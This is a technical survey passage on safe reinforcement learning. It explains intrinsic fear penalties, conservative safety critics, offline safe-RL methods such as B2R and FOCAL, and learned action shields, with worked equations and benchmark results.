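A blocker can stop dangerous actions without changing what the agent tries to do. A penalty lowers the agent's reward for those actions, so the agent learns to avoid them. In the Pong experiments, however, the penalized agents kept forgetting to stay out of the forbidden zone. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016, revised up to 2018), Lipton, Kumar and colleagues had proposed a penalty meant to outlast such forgetting. A separate network learns to recognize the states that come shortly before an accident, and the agent loses reward when it enters one. They call the method *intrinsic fear* because the penalty comes from the agent's own learning system and not from the game.

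### Why an agent forgets its accidents

The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), the kind that Kenton and colleagues later tested in mazes. A DQN trains one neural network on samples of its past experience. Accidents are common in those samples while the agent plays badly but become rare once it plays well. Suppose an agent has 100 accidents early on and then plays safely until it has stored ten million steps. If each update uses 32 random steps from the store, the network trains on an accident about once in 3,000 updates. The other updates can change its estimates for dangerous states, because it uses the same parameters for every state. Eventually the agent may return to dangerous states, have another accident and start the cycle again. This cycle is the "Sisyphean curse" of the title, named after the king in Greek myth who had to roll the same boulder uphill forever.

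Lipton and colleagues tried to fix this by showing the DQN its accidents more often, but found no improvement over an ordinary DQN.

Current algorithms still forget old skills as they learn new ones. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car on four parking layouts, one after another, for 500,000 steps each. Two of their three algorithms lost the first skill as soon as the layout changed. The third, SAC, stores its last million steps and learns from them repeatedly. It could still park in the first layout until about step 1.25 million, by which time new experience was overwriting the old examples. When the researchers mixed the layouts throughout training, every algorithm did about as well as when it learned each layout separately, so the networks had enough capacity for all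 four.

Preserving a skill can also conflict with respecting a safety limit. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), simulated robots had to obey a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. Existing methods generally failed to both stay within the limit and avoid forgetting.

### The penalty and the two buffers

After each step, a DQN moves its estimate of the action it took towards a *target*, which is the reward it received plus the value of the best action in the next state. Intrinsic fear subtracts a third term. Without the usual discount on later rewards, the target is

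y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The second network, the *fear model*, outputs F(s′), an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely s′ is to lead to an accident within k steps. The *fear factor* λ scales the penalty. If r is 1, the best next action is worth 20 and F(s′) is 0.4, then the target is 20.8 with λ = 0.5 and 5 with λ = 40. If the step ends the game, the target is r − λ.

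The researchers only need a way to detect an accident once it has happened, so they do not have to specify which states are dangerous. After an accident, the program puts the last k states of the episode into a danger buffer and all earlier states into a safe buffer, where k is the *fear radius*. With a radius of 20, an accident at step 200 yields 20 danger states and 180 safe ones. An episode shorter than the radius yields only danger states.

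After every step in the game, the fear model trains on a small batch drawn half from each buffer, so half of its examples come from the steps leading up to an accident, even if the last accident was a million steps ago. The DQN may forget what happened in those states, but the fear model still trains on them and continues to lower the DQN's targets.

The equal split also makes the fear model overestimate danger. Suppose 10% of the labelled states are dangerous, and one kind of state is followed by an accident on one visit in ten. In batches that are half dangerous, that kind of state is labelled dangerous about half the time, so F will be near 0.5 instead of 0.1. The overestimate grows as safe states accumulate, which pushes the learned boundary outward and makes false prohibitions more likely.

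Ten years later, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, used the same two-buffer arrangement for a simulated four-legged robot, for the same reason. They drew 80% of each batch from the unsafe buffer.

### Distance counted in steps

Lipton and colleagues define the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps that leads from one to the other. This distance may not match how similar the states look. For example, two screens that look almost identical may be many steps apart.

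In the corridor with the pit, a radius measured in steps can work better than one measured in distance. An agent that makes ten decisions per unit of time and runs at speed v without braking covers 0.1kv in k steps. It needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so the radius begins early enough for it to brake in time if k is at least 5v, which is 5 steps at speed 1 and 9 steps at speed 1.73. A radius of 9 steps therefore covers the faster agent's stopping distance and forbids only 0.4 units of safe floor to the slower one. A fixed margin of 1.5 units would forbid the slower agent a whole unit of safe floor.

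The labels only approximate this distance, because the program counts the steps the agent happened to take. If an agent stands three steps from the edge but wanders for fifty steps before falling, the program would label its starting state safe. A state labeled dangerous did lead to an accident within k steps, but a state labeled safe may also lie inside the danger zone.

Counting steps can label only recorded states. The fear model scores a new state from its input, which in the Atari games is the screen. It will give a high score to a harmless screen that resembles the approach to an accident, and may give a low score to a danger unlike those in its training data, as the corner in Road Runner was for the blocker.

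*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) drops the step count and bases the penalty on resemblance alone. The program stores unsafe states in compressed form and penalizes a new state according to its distance d from the ten nearest ones. Each contributes 0.001/(d² + 0.001) to a sum, and the penalty is the square root of that sum, rescaled. The contribution is 1 for an exact match, about one half at a distance of 0.03 and one eleventh at 0.1. An early state that looks nothing like the accident it leads to gets almost no direct penalty, although the agent's estimate of future costs can pass some of the penalty from later states back to it.

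The method also adjusts the weight of the penalty, raising it when the agent has underestimated its costs and lowering it when the agent has overestimated them. When Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agents earned less reward. The agents also broke the safety limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3, so a larger penalty did not reliably make them safer.

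### What the penalty can cost

An agent that is penalized for entering a danger zone may give up good options near the zone's edge. The first theorem in the intrinsic fear paper bounds this loss. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the fear model gives no penalty outside the danger zone, and that the best policy for the ordinary rewards is in the zone with probability at most ε. Under these assumptions, an agent that learns the best policy for the penalized rewards loses at most λε in average reward per step.

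The proof compares π*, the best policy under the ordinary rewards, with π̃, the best policy under the penalized rewards. J is the average return without the penalty, and J_F is the average return with it.

1. If π* has to pay the penalty, it pays at most λ on a share ε of its steps, so J_F(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε.
2. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalized rewards, J_F(π̃) ≥ J_F(π*).
3. The penalty never adds reward, so taking it away cannot lower a policy's return: J(π̃) ≥ J_F(π̃).

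Together these give J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε.

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01, so if the best policy earns 0.80 per step, the fearful agent earns at least 0.79. If the only good route instead runs along a cliff, and the best policy spends 60% of its time in the danger zone (ε = 0.6), the permitted loss rises to 0.30 and the agent may earn as little as 0.50. With λ = 40, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025, because the permitted loss is then 1, the most that any policy could earn.

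The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. If the reward is the agent's height on a hill, from 0 to 1, an agent that stays around 0.9 gives up at most about 0.1 per step, however large λ is. The theorem bounds only the loss of reward, so an agent could meet the bound and still have accidents.

Whether a penalty is large enough to prevent accidents is a separate calculation, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* works out for an environment without randomness. In its setup, an agent that has an accident receives −C on every later step. Safe actions are then worth more than unsafe ones if

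C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards, H is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the accident, and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if the delay is 10 steps and 1.73 if it is 100. A longer delay calls for a larger penalty because the agent collects more reward before it pays. Lipton and colleagues had no such formula and chose λ separately for different games.

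Their second theorem deals with a fear model that makes mistakes. The possible loss grows with λ times the model's average error, and with high probability that error is at most

3200 × (V + log(1/δ))/N

N is the number of labelled examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how many different boundaries the model can draw. More examples tighten the bound, and a more flexible model loosens it. Errors add up over time, so an agent with a poor fear model may do better by planning less far ahead.

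The constant makes this bound too loose to be useful. For a linear boundary over four inputs, V is 5. With δ = 0.05, N has to exceed about 25,600 before the bound falls below 1, the largest possible error. N would have to be far larger for a neural network. The examples also come from an earlier policy, and after the next update the agent visits different states. The paper's appendix accounts for this by adding a term, λ times the change in which states the agent visits, times a factor that grows with the planning horizon.

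### Five games

Lipton and colleagues designed the first game, Adventure Seeker, to expose forgetting. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the player's position, so it increases with height, but a player who goes past either end falls off. A good policy moves right when the player is below some point and left when the player is above it. The ordinary DQN found such a policy quickly, but with further training it began moving right from every position. With a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs.

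In Cart-Pole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 point per step. An accident happens when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. A perfect policy never drops the pole. The ordinary DQN eventually had accidents at a constant rate, while agents with intrinsic fear did far better.

The three Atari games used a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, and every lost life counted as an accident. The results differed a good deal:

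- In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. The ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The likely reason is that each collision gave it something to learn from before it had ever scored.
- In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not hit them, intrinsic fear also brought a large improvement.
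- In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the agent with intrinsic fear scored much higher but died about as often as the ordinary one.

The researchers suggest that the Seaquest agent had learned to trade lives for points. The settings allow this, because the total penalty for five steps through the danger zone is at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and an agent that gains more than that by taking the risk still comes out ahead. Intrinsic fear succeeded in Seaquest as measured by score, but it did little to prevent accidents.

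### A radius that starts too late

For Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues first tried a short radius. Some agents survived for millions of steps, but others had many accidents. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a danger score above zero for exactly the last five moves before an accident, when nothing could save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual rise gave the DQN more to learn from. They widened the radius to 20. In many of their problems, the best radius was wider than they would have expected from their knowledge of the game.

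If the zone contains only irrecoverable states, the agent receives the penalty whatever it does there. In principle, the penalty still reaches the last state where the agent can avoid the accident, because each state's value feeds into the target of the one before. But this depends on the DQN's own estimates, which it forgets. A wider radius applies the penalty directly to states where the agent can still turn away.

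Ju and colleagues measured the effect of the radius more systematically. Their network predicts whether the robot will fall within the next H steps, and a shield uses the prediction to adjust the robot's movements. They trained it on flat ground and tested it with stronger pushes and on uneven terrain, for H = 1, 10, 25 and 50. With H = 1, the shield reacted too late. With H = 50, it became so cautious that the robot received less reward and sometimes fell more often. The most consistent setting was 25 steps, or half a second. Because early warnings are less certain, they weighted each unsafe label by 0.95 to the power of the number of steps before the fall, so a label 25 steps before the fall has 28% of the weight of a label at the fall.

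They also compared their predictor with SafeFall, a fall detector for humanoid robots that treats only the last 100 milliseconds before a fall as unsafe, which is a radius of 5 at 50 steps per second. On flat ground, SafeFall warned an average of 12 steps before the fall, and the new predictor warned 30 steps before. The new predictor missed fewer dangers (8% against 17%) but raised more false alarms (7% against 2%). A late warning matters less for SafeFall's original purpose, which is to switch the robot to a movement that softens the fall.

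### One threshold and a comparison with anxiety

The intrinsic fear penalty has to be learned from accidents. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent to avoid a danger it had never encountered. They tested it in Sidewalk, a simulated 3D world where the agent sees only what is in front of it and has to reach a goal without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ends the episode but carries no negative reward, so the agent gets no direct signal that it did something wrong.

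The researchers recorded 38 three-step sequences of an agent approaching the street and 38 of an agent moving elsewhere. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. During the agent's training, the network compared the agent's last three views with what it had stored and estimated the probability that the agent was heading for the street. If this probability exceeded a threshold, the agent received a penalty. Lowering the threshold widens the boundary around the street examples, because even a faint resemblance to them is then penalized.

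Each version trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps, in five separate runs. The averages were:

| Version | Steps per episode | Penalty per episode | Reward from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear penalty | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 6.2 | 0.001 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 3.6 | 0.000 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 9.5 | 0.001 |
| Earlier method, single images | 60.8 | 29.6 | 0.000 |

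Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalized anxiety disorder. According to the theory they cite, people with the disorder store irrelevant features of a threat and so feel at risk almost everywhere. In one run at 0.25, the agent moved to a spot where it received no penalty and avoided anything that resembled danger. At 0.95, the agents took more risks and came across the goal more often.

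The results support the comparison only weakly. The researchers expected the lowest threshold to produce the longest episodes, but the middle one did, and results varied enough between runs that the two overlapped. No version learned the task. The best reward at any threshold was 0.082, while an earlier method that started from a known good policy averaged 0.769. Also, according to the theory, the disorder comes from which features the network stores, but the experiment changed only how much resemblance triggered the penalty.

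The clearest result is the failure of the earlier method, which compared single images instead of sequences. It penalized the agent by about half a point per step, and agents with this penalty lasted only about half as long as agents with none. Because every step was penalized, the agent did best by ending the episode quickly, and the quickest way to do that was to enter the street.

Intrinsic fear could fail in the same way if its fear model raised false alarms everywhere. In Adventure Seeker, falling carries a one-time penalty of 40. A false danger score of 0.1 subtracts 4 on every step, and the reward is at most 1, so the player loses at least 3 per step. After 14 steps, the player would have lost more by staying on the hill than by falling off.

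## A safety critic trained to overestimate the chance of failure

A *safety critic* is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. Unlike intrinsic fear, it has no designer-chosen radius that limits how early the warning starts. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. The only safety information the agent gets from its environment is whether it has just failed.

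### Estimates built on later estimates

As in a DQN, training moves Q(s, a) towards a target after each step. If the step ended in failure, the target is 1. Otherwise it is γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state and the action the policy would take there, where γ is the discount factor (0.99 in these experiments). If a robot takes a bad action and falls immediately, the estimate for that action moves towards 1, the one before it towards 0.99 and the one before that towards 0.98. High estimates spread back in this way until they reach a state where the policy usually takes a different action. The discount makes the critic underestimate the chance of distant failures, so a certain failure 100 steps away gets an estimate of only 0.37.

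The critic is prone to error when it rates the action the policy would take next, because the agent may never have tried that action in that state. The network then bases its estimate on similar cases it has seen. Suppose ten untried actions each have a true risk of 20%, and the network's estimates for them range from 5% to 35%. A policy trained to avoid high estimates will favour the action rated at 5%, and training will then pass that 5% back to the states before it. Random errors in the critic become a consistent underestimate of risk. The Road Runner agent found the gap in its blocker through a similar selection.

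### Raising the estimate for what the policy wants to do

Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter this by adding two terms to the usual training objective. They adapted the terms from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data that deliberately underestimates rewards, and reversed the sign. The critic is trained to minimize

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

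The last term is the standard one, which moves each estimate towards its target. The estimates for the policy's actions have a minus sign, so training raises them. Training also lowers the estimates for recorded actions, which keeps the critic from rating everything as dangerous. The weight α sets the strength of both effects.

For a single state with a separate estimate for each action, the minimum is easy to calculate:

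Q = target + α × (π/β − 1)

Here π is the probability that the policy picks the action, and β is the action's share of the records for that state. Suppose the records contain braking and accelerating equally often, the policy now accelerates 60% of the time, and α is 0.5. The estimate for accelerating ends up 0.1 above its target, and the estimate for braking 0.1 below. With the same α, if an action makes up 5% of the records but the policy picks it 20% of the time, the formula adds 1.5, and the estimate reaches 1, the maximum allowed.

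The critic therefore overestimates risk on average over the actions the policy would choose, but not for every action. In the first example, it overestimates by 0.02 on average but underestimates the risk of braking. The overestimate also disappears when the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities as in the records. This may be why α hardly mattered in the experiments, with values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 giving nearly the same performance. The agent collected its data with recent versions of its own policy, so π and β were probably close.

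### A threshold that follows the failure record

During training, the critic also checks actions before the agent takes them. The agent samples an action from its policy and accepts it if the critic's estimate, Q(s, a), is at or below a threshold ε. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Without this limit, a critic that overestimates heavily might reject every action, and the agent would sample forever.

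The researchers describe their working version slightly differently. The agent draws 100 actions and, among those that pass the threshold, takes the one with the lowest estimated chance of failure. Taken literally, this selects the action with the lowest estimate of all 100 whether or not any of them pass, so the threshold would affect only the theory, not the agent's choice.

The threshold changes after each round of training:

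ε = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate)

χ is the share of episodes that the designer allows to end in failure. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.1 and a recent failure rate of 0.04, ε is 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006. The agent may then take only actions with an estimated failure probability of at most 0.06%, although its record is still six percentage points below the limit. The factor 1 − γ spreads this slack over about 100 steps. That is a strict way to spend it, because each estimate already includes all later failures.

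If the recent failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold becomes negative. At a failure rate of 0.15, it is −0.0005. Probabilities can't be negative, so the agent takes the least risky of its 100 samples at every step until its failure rate falls. A few failures can cause this, since in a round of 25 episodes one failure gives a rate of 0.04 and three give 0.12. With χ = 0, the threshold is never above zero, even after a round with no failures.

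The safety critic's threshold changes in response to accidents, unlike ε in Könighofer and colleagues' shield. But it changes only from one round to the next, so it does not limit the risk that an agent accumulates within an episode.

### What the bound guarantees

The critic also shapes the policy itself. Each update increases the expected reward minus a penalty for estimated risk, and the penalty's weight λ adjusts during training. A second limit, δ, restricts how far one update may move the policy, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

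χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × A/(1 − γ)²

The argument starts from the action check, which keeps the old policy's failure rate plus the estimated extra risk of the new actions at or below χ. The researchers measured that failure rate on a finite number of episodes, so they add ζ, the sampling error, which shrinks with more data. They then subtract Δ, the average amount by which the critic overestimates the extra risk. The last term accounts for the changed policy visiting different states from those where the old policy collected its data. In this term, A is the largest average extra risk in any state.

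So a larger overestimate lowers the upper bound on failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show that a large enough α would bring the bound below χ, but their own settings do not come near this. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and A at its worst-case value of 2, the last term is about 2,800, while a bound on a probability is useful only below 1. To cancel that term, Δ would have to exceed 28, but it cannot be larger than 2 if the estimates stay between 0 and 1. With a more realistic Δ of 0.1, δ, which limits how far the policy can move per update, would have to be about a hundred-thousandth as large. The true value of A is probably much smaller than 2, but nobody can calculate it before the update. The limit on step size also weakens the overestimate, because it keeps successive policies close together and π/β near 1.

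A second theorem bounds how far the agent's reward falls below the best possible. The safety limit adds a term to this bound that is larger for a stricter χ and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates, so in theory the limit delays learning without preventing it. A larger Δ improves the bound, but the theorem leaves out the most obvious drawback of pessimism, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge. A critic that heavily overestimates the chance of failure would bring the agent to a halt.

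A third result is that if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t over training, total failures grow at most with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps about doubles the bound on failures.

### Five robot tasks

All the experiments were in simulation. In two of them, a point-shaped agent or a car crosses a maze with traps and dies after spending 25 steps inside them. In two others, a robot arm pushes a block to a goal and fails if the block topples or leaves a marked area. In the last, a four-legged Laikago robot has to walk fast without falling. That task was so difficult that every method started with a controller already trained to keep the robot standing.

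The researchers compared their agent with four others:

- ordinary reinforcement learning with no safety limit;
- the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure;
- constrained policy optimization, a 2017 method that keeps expected costs under a limit;
- a safety critic made of 20 networks, which uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

The conservative critic reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, and its returns were comparable to or better than those of all the other methods. Most of the advantage came early, since constrained policy optimization and the 20-network critic also got close to zero failures per episode eventually, but had more accidents before that. Each method ran with only four random seeds. Such critics did less well in later comparisons with other shields and robot filters.

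A stricter χ led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theorems do not account for. An agent that learns about danger only by failing has to fail a few times before its critic has anything to generalize from. Raising the estimates for untried actions does not solve this, because the agent has tried almost nothing at the start, and equally high estimates for every action give it no reason to prefer one.

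In the car task, failures fell further when the researchers gave each method 1,000 recorded steps, with every step inside a trap labeled unsafe. A car in a trap may still have up to 24 steps to get out, so these labels mark danger while the car can still avoid failure.

A critic built to be pessimistic may not stay that way when conditions change, either. Ju and colleagues also tested a critic that predicts whether the walking robot from the previous section will fall, using a standard model of the robot's movements. It combines several predictions and gives extra weight to the worst. When they changed the conditions a great deal, the shield based on this critic sometimes intervened too early and sometimes missed an imminent fall, depending on the direction of the model's error.

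### Learning from a fixed record

An agent that learns *offline*, from a fixed set of recorded runs, has no accidents during training. But it cannot test its guesses about untried actions, so overestimating cost is a natural precaution. *LexiSafe* (2026) does this with an asymmetric training loss, meant to avoid underestimating the cost of a state.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the labels on the records. Its method, B2R, is built on a transformer that predicts the next action from the recent past and two numbers, the reward still to earn and the cost still allowed. An earlier model of this kind, the Constrained Decision Transformer, learns what to do with a budget of 10 mainly from runs that cost about 10. Such runs are often rare, and a small mistake in them is enough to break the limit.

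B2R first discards every run that cost more than the limit κ, then adds each remaining run's unused budget, κ minus its total cost, to the "cost still allowed" label at every step. If the limit is 10 and a run cost 4, this changes its labels from falling from 4 to 0 to falling from 10 to 6. Runs that cost 0, 4 and 9 all become examples of what to do with a budget of 10. The model therefore learns from the whole safe region, and most of its examples stay some distance from the limit.

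This distance is a by-product of the data. B2R's safety theorem assumes a margin m, but the algorithm doesn't set one, and it keeps runs right up to κ. The theorem also assumes that the model's implicit cost predictions are wrong by at most σ per step on average, that these errors add up to less than m over the H steps of an episode, and that the planned cost stays at least m/2 below the limit. It then puts the probability of staying within the limit at

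1 − exp(−(m − σH)²/(2HC²))

or more, where C is the highest possible cost of a step. For 200 steps with C = 1 and m − σH = 3, that is a guarantee of only about 2%. The published proof has a gap as well, because its steps add up to a total cost of at most κ + m/2, which is over the limit.

The experimental results are much stronger than the theorem. On a benchmark of 38 simulated robot and driving tasks, B2R kept its average cost within the limit on 35 and had the highest reward of any safe method on 20. It exceeded the limit on the other three, in which a car or a four-legged robot moves in a circle near a boundary. In the recorded runs for those tasks, the runs with high rewards also had high costs. B2R also needs enough safe runs. With 5% of the safe runs, its cost on two other circle tasks rose to about 2.4 times the limit, but with 20% it stayed within the limit on both.

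Su and colleagues also tested whether a simple margin would work as well, by setting the older transformer's target to 70% of the permitted cost. In the table, a reward of 0 matches the worst recorded run and 1 the best, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | Aim at the full limit: reward, cost | Aim at 70%: reward, cost | B2R: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.95, 0.40 | 0.99, 0.42 |
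| Car driving in a circle | 0.72, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.68 |
| Road driving, medium difficulty | 0.81, 1.92 | 0.86, 1.85 | 0.88, 0.63 |
| Road driving, hard, dense traffic | 0.25, 0.65 | 0.19, 0.40 | 0.48, 0.58 |

On the medium road, the margin barely changed the cost, which stayed far over the limit. On the hard road, the model was already safe, and the margin cut its reward by about a quarter. Lowering the target cannot help much if the model has too few examples of how to reach it.

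### How much reward the caution costs

The clearest case of too much caution is CPQ, an offline method from 2022 that treats actions unlike those in the data as unsafe. On the benchmark's road-driving tasks, Su and colleagues found that its average cost was only 6% of the limit, but its reward was −0.06, worse than the worst recorded run. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the whole family of offline methods that trade reward against cost with an adjustable penalty as either unstable or so conservative that they earn almost no reward.

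The same rule can also produce unsafe behavior. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, tested CPQ with tighter limits. It again earned no reward in the road tasks, but in a task where a car must reach buttons, its safety cost was 40 times the limit. Penalizing unfamiliar actions evidently did not make this agent cautious in every task.

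FISOR, a method from 2024, is more consistently cautious. It learns which states still allow the agent to avoid every future violation, and in other states it tries only to reduce the harm. Su and colleagues compared it with B2R on six tasks with tight limits, and both were safe on all six. FISOR's average reward was 0.46 and B2R's was 0.64. On two of the tasks, FISOR's cost was zero while B2R's was 98% or 99% of the limit, so FISOR gave up some of the reward in exchange for a real safety margin. On the three driving tasks, however, FISOR earned less reward without being safer.

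Keswani and colleagues' own method, FOCAL, shows that much of such a loss can come from how an agent uses a pessimistic critic. FOCAL trains two critics to estimate danger and uses the more pessimistic estimate. For each decision, it generates a set of candidate actions (16 in one of the tests), removes those the critics rate as unsafe, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. If none are left, it takes the least dangerous candidate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' working version favors the lowest-risk action even among those that pass. FOCAL and FISOR both kept their average safety cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. On the nine tasks from one robot suite, both used 39% of the permitted safety cost on average, but FOCAL's reward was 0.47 and FISOR's was 0.33. On the driving tasks, FOCAL earned about the same reward as FISOR at nearly three times the safety cost.

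"Safe" in these comparisons means that the average cost per episode stays under a limit, so individual episodes can exceed it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues aim for a stricter standard, which is to avoid failures that end an episode.

Agents that can still collect data can recover reward lost to pessimism. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, combine conservative cost estimates with exploration that is optimistic about reward but has a bounded cost. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four cost estimates, which makes the agent most cautious where they disagree. Its agent behaved more conservatively on the simulated robot for which its predictions were least accurate.

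*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of caution can fade. Its agent starts with a backup policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the backup. If the total reaches the budget, the backup takes over. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the agent's models of the world disagree. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10, the agent has incurred a cost of 6, and the estimate is an expected future cost of 2 plus an uncertainty penalty of 3. The total is 11, so the backup takes over. If more data reduce the penalty to 1, the total falls to 9 and the agent may take the action.

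At first, the agent may be barred from using the best policy even though that policy is safe. The agent gets a bonus for visiting places where its models are uncertain, as long as it stays within the budget, and what it learns there lets it use more of the safe policies. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average loss of reward per episode shrinks towards zero while the expected cost stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the backup is safe and that the models' uncertainty estimates are not too low.

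They also tried the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five training runs, the car stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the reward of the backup policy.

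## Shields that compare each action with recorded accidents

A safety critic has to estimate the risk of every action, including those the agent has never tried. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a shield that uses a table instead of these estimates. Whenever an action ends in disaster, the program stores the state and the action in the table, and the agent may never take that action in that state again. This applies the exact-memory rule from the corridor to actions.

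If the program identifies disasters correctly, the table contains no false prohibitions and the agent never makes the same mistake twice. Several agents can share one table, so each avoids the others' mistakes. But the table doesn't prevent disasters that haven't happened yet.

The table works only if it stores the action that made the disaster unavoidable. That action may come well before the accident, as the jump does in CoinRun. Shperberg and colleagues assumed that the agent receives a correct label identifying that action. They suggested that the label could come from running a simulator backward or from experts who investigate each case, as they do after aviation accidents.

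The researchers tested the table in a grid world where an agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava. To rule out generalization from one kind of accident to another, they hid the lava from the agent and gave it only a code for the current arrangement. The agent with the table, the narrowest possible prohibition, soon found the best route. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm had fewer accidents, but only because they learned to hardly move. An ordinary agent with no safety method usually stopped moving too, and the researchers conjecture that it had repeated heavily penalized mistakes until staying put seemed best.

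Ten agents reached the best policy about ten times faster when they shared a table than with separate tables. A follow-up, *A Rule-based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022), accumulates safety rules from accidents.

### Why a near match almost never occurs

A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never returns to exactly the same state. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) therefore rounded the stored numbers to one decimal place when they tried a tabular shield on a simulated car in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*. The shield blocked an action if every rounded number matched a stored accident, so each number could differ by up to 0.1 and still match.

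In the simplest task, the state is 32 sensor readings and the action is two numbers. If each of the 34 numbers had a 90% chance of matching, independently of the others, all of them would match about 3% of the time. With a 50% chance each, they would all match about once in 17 billion comparisons. The tabular shield blocked no actions in any task, and the car performed about as it did without a shield.

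A larger radius would block more actions, but raw distance is a poor measure of danger. The car senses obstacles in 16 directions. Suppose a reading of 0.9 means an obstacle is very close and 0 means none is in range. Just before a crash, the forward sensor reads 0.9 and the others read 0. If the car were turned slightly, the same obstacle would show up on the neighbouring sensor instead. Two readings would change by 0.9, so the distance between the two states would be √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27. On an empty road, only the forward reading would differ from the crash, and the distance would be 0.9. The empty road therefore counts as closer to the recorded crash than the same crash from a slightly different angle. The other 16 readings give the direction of the goal, and differences in them change the distance without making a collision more or less likely.

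*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) avoids this problem by grouping observations by what happens after them. In its experiments, generalizing this way reduced the number of safety violations.

### A map learned from crashes

ADVICE, the shield that Bethell and colleagues designed, learns its own distance measure. For the first 1,000 episodes, the car drives with no protection while it learns by DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. The program then labels the recorded state-action pairs by their place in the episode and how it ended:

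- The last pair before a crash is unsafe.
- The last pair before the car reaches its goal is safe.
- The first pair of every episode is safe.
- Everything in between is inconclusive, and the program leaves it out.

An episode can last 1,000 steps but supplies at most two labels. The unsafe label marks only the final action, like a fear radius of one step. When a car can no longer brake in time, it is usually still in the inconclusive part of the episode, which has no labels. How early the shield reacts therefore depends on the network's output for unlabeled states.

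Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, had also used steps from the middle of the episode. Their classifier compares steps from runs that ended badly with steps drawn at random from all runs. Harmless steps appear in both groups, so their estimated risk stays low, and nobody has to decide which steps are safe. The agent ends an episode early if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold η. If the risk rises linearly from p₀ at the start to 1 at an accident H steps later, the agent stops after about H × (η − p₀)/(1 − p₀) steps. With p₀ = 0.1 and H = 100, a threshold of 0.5 stops it after 44 steps and 0.8 after 77. The higher threshold lets the agent explore for longer but stops it only 23 steps before the accident.

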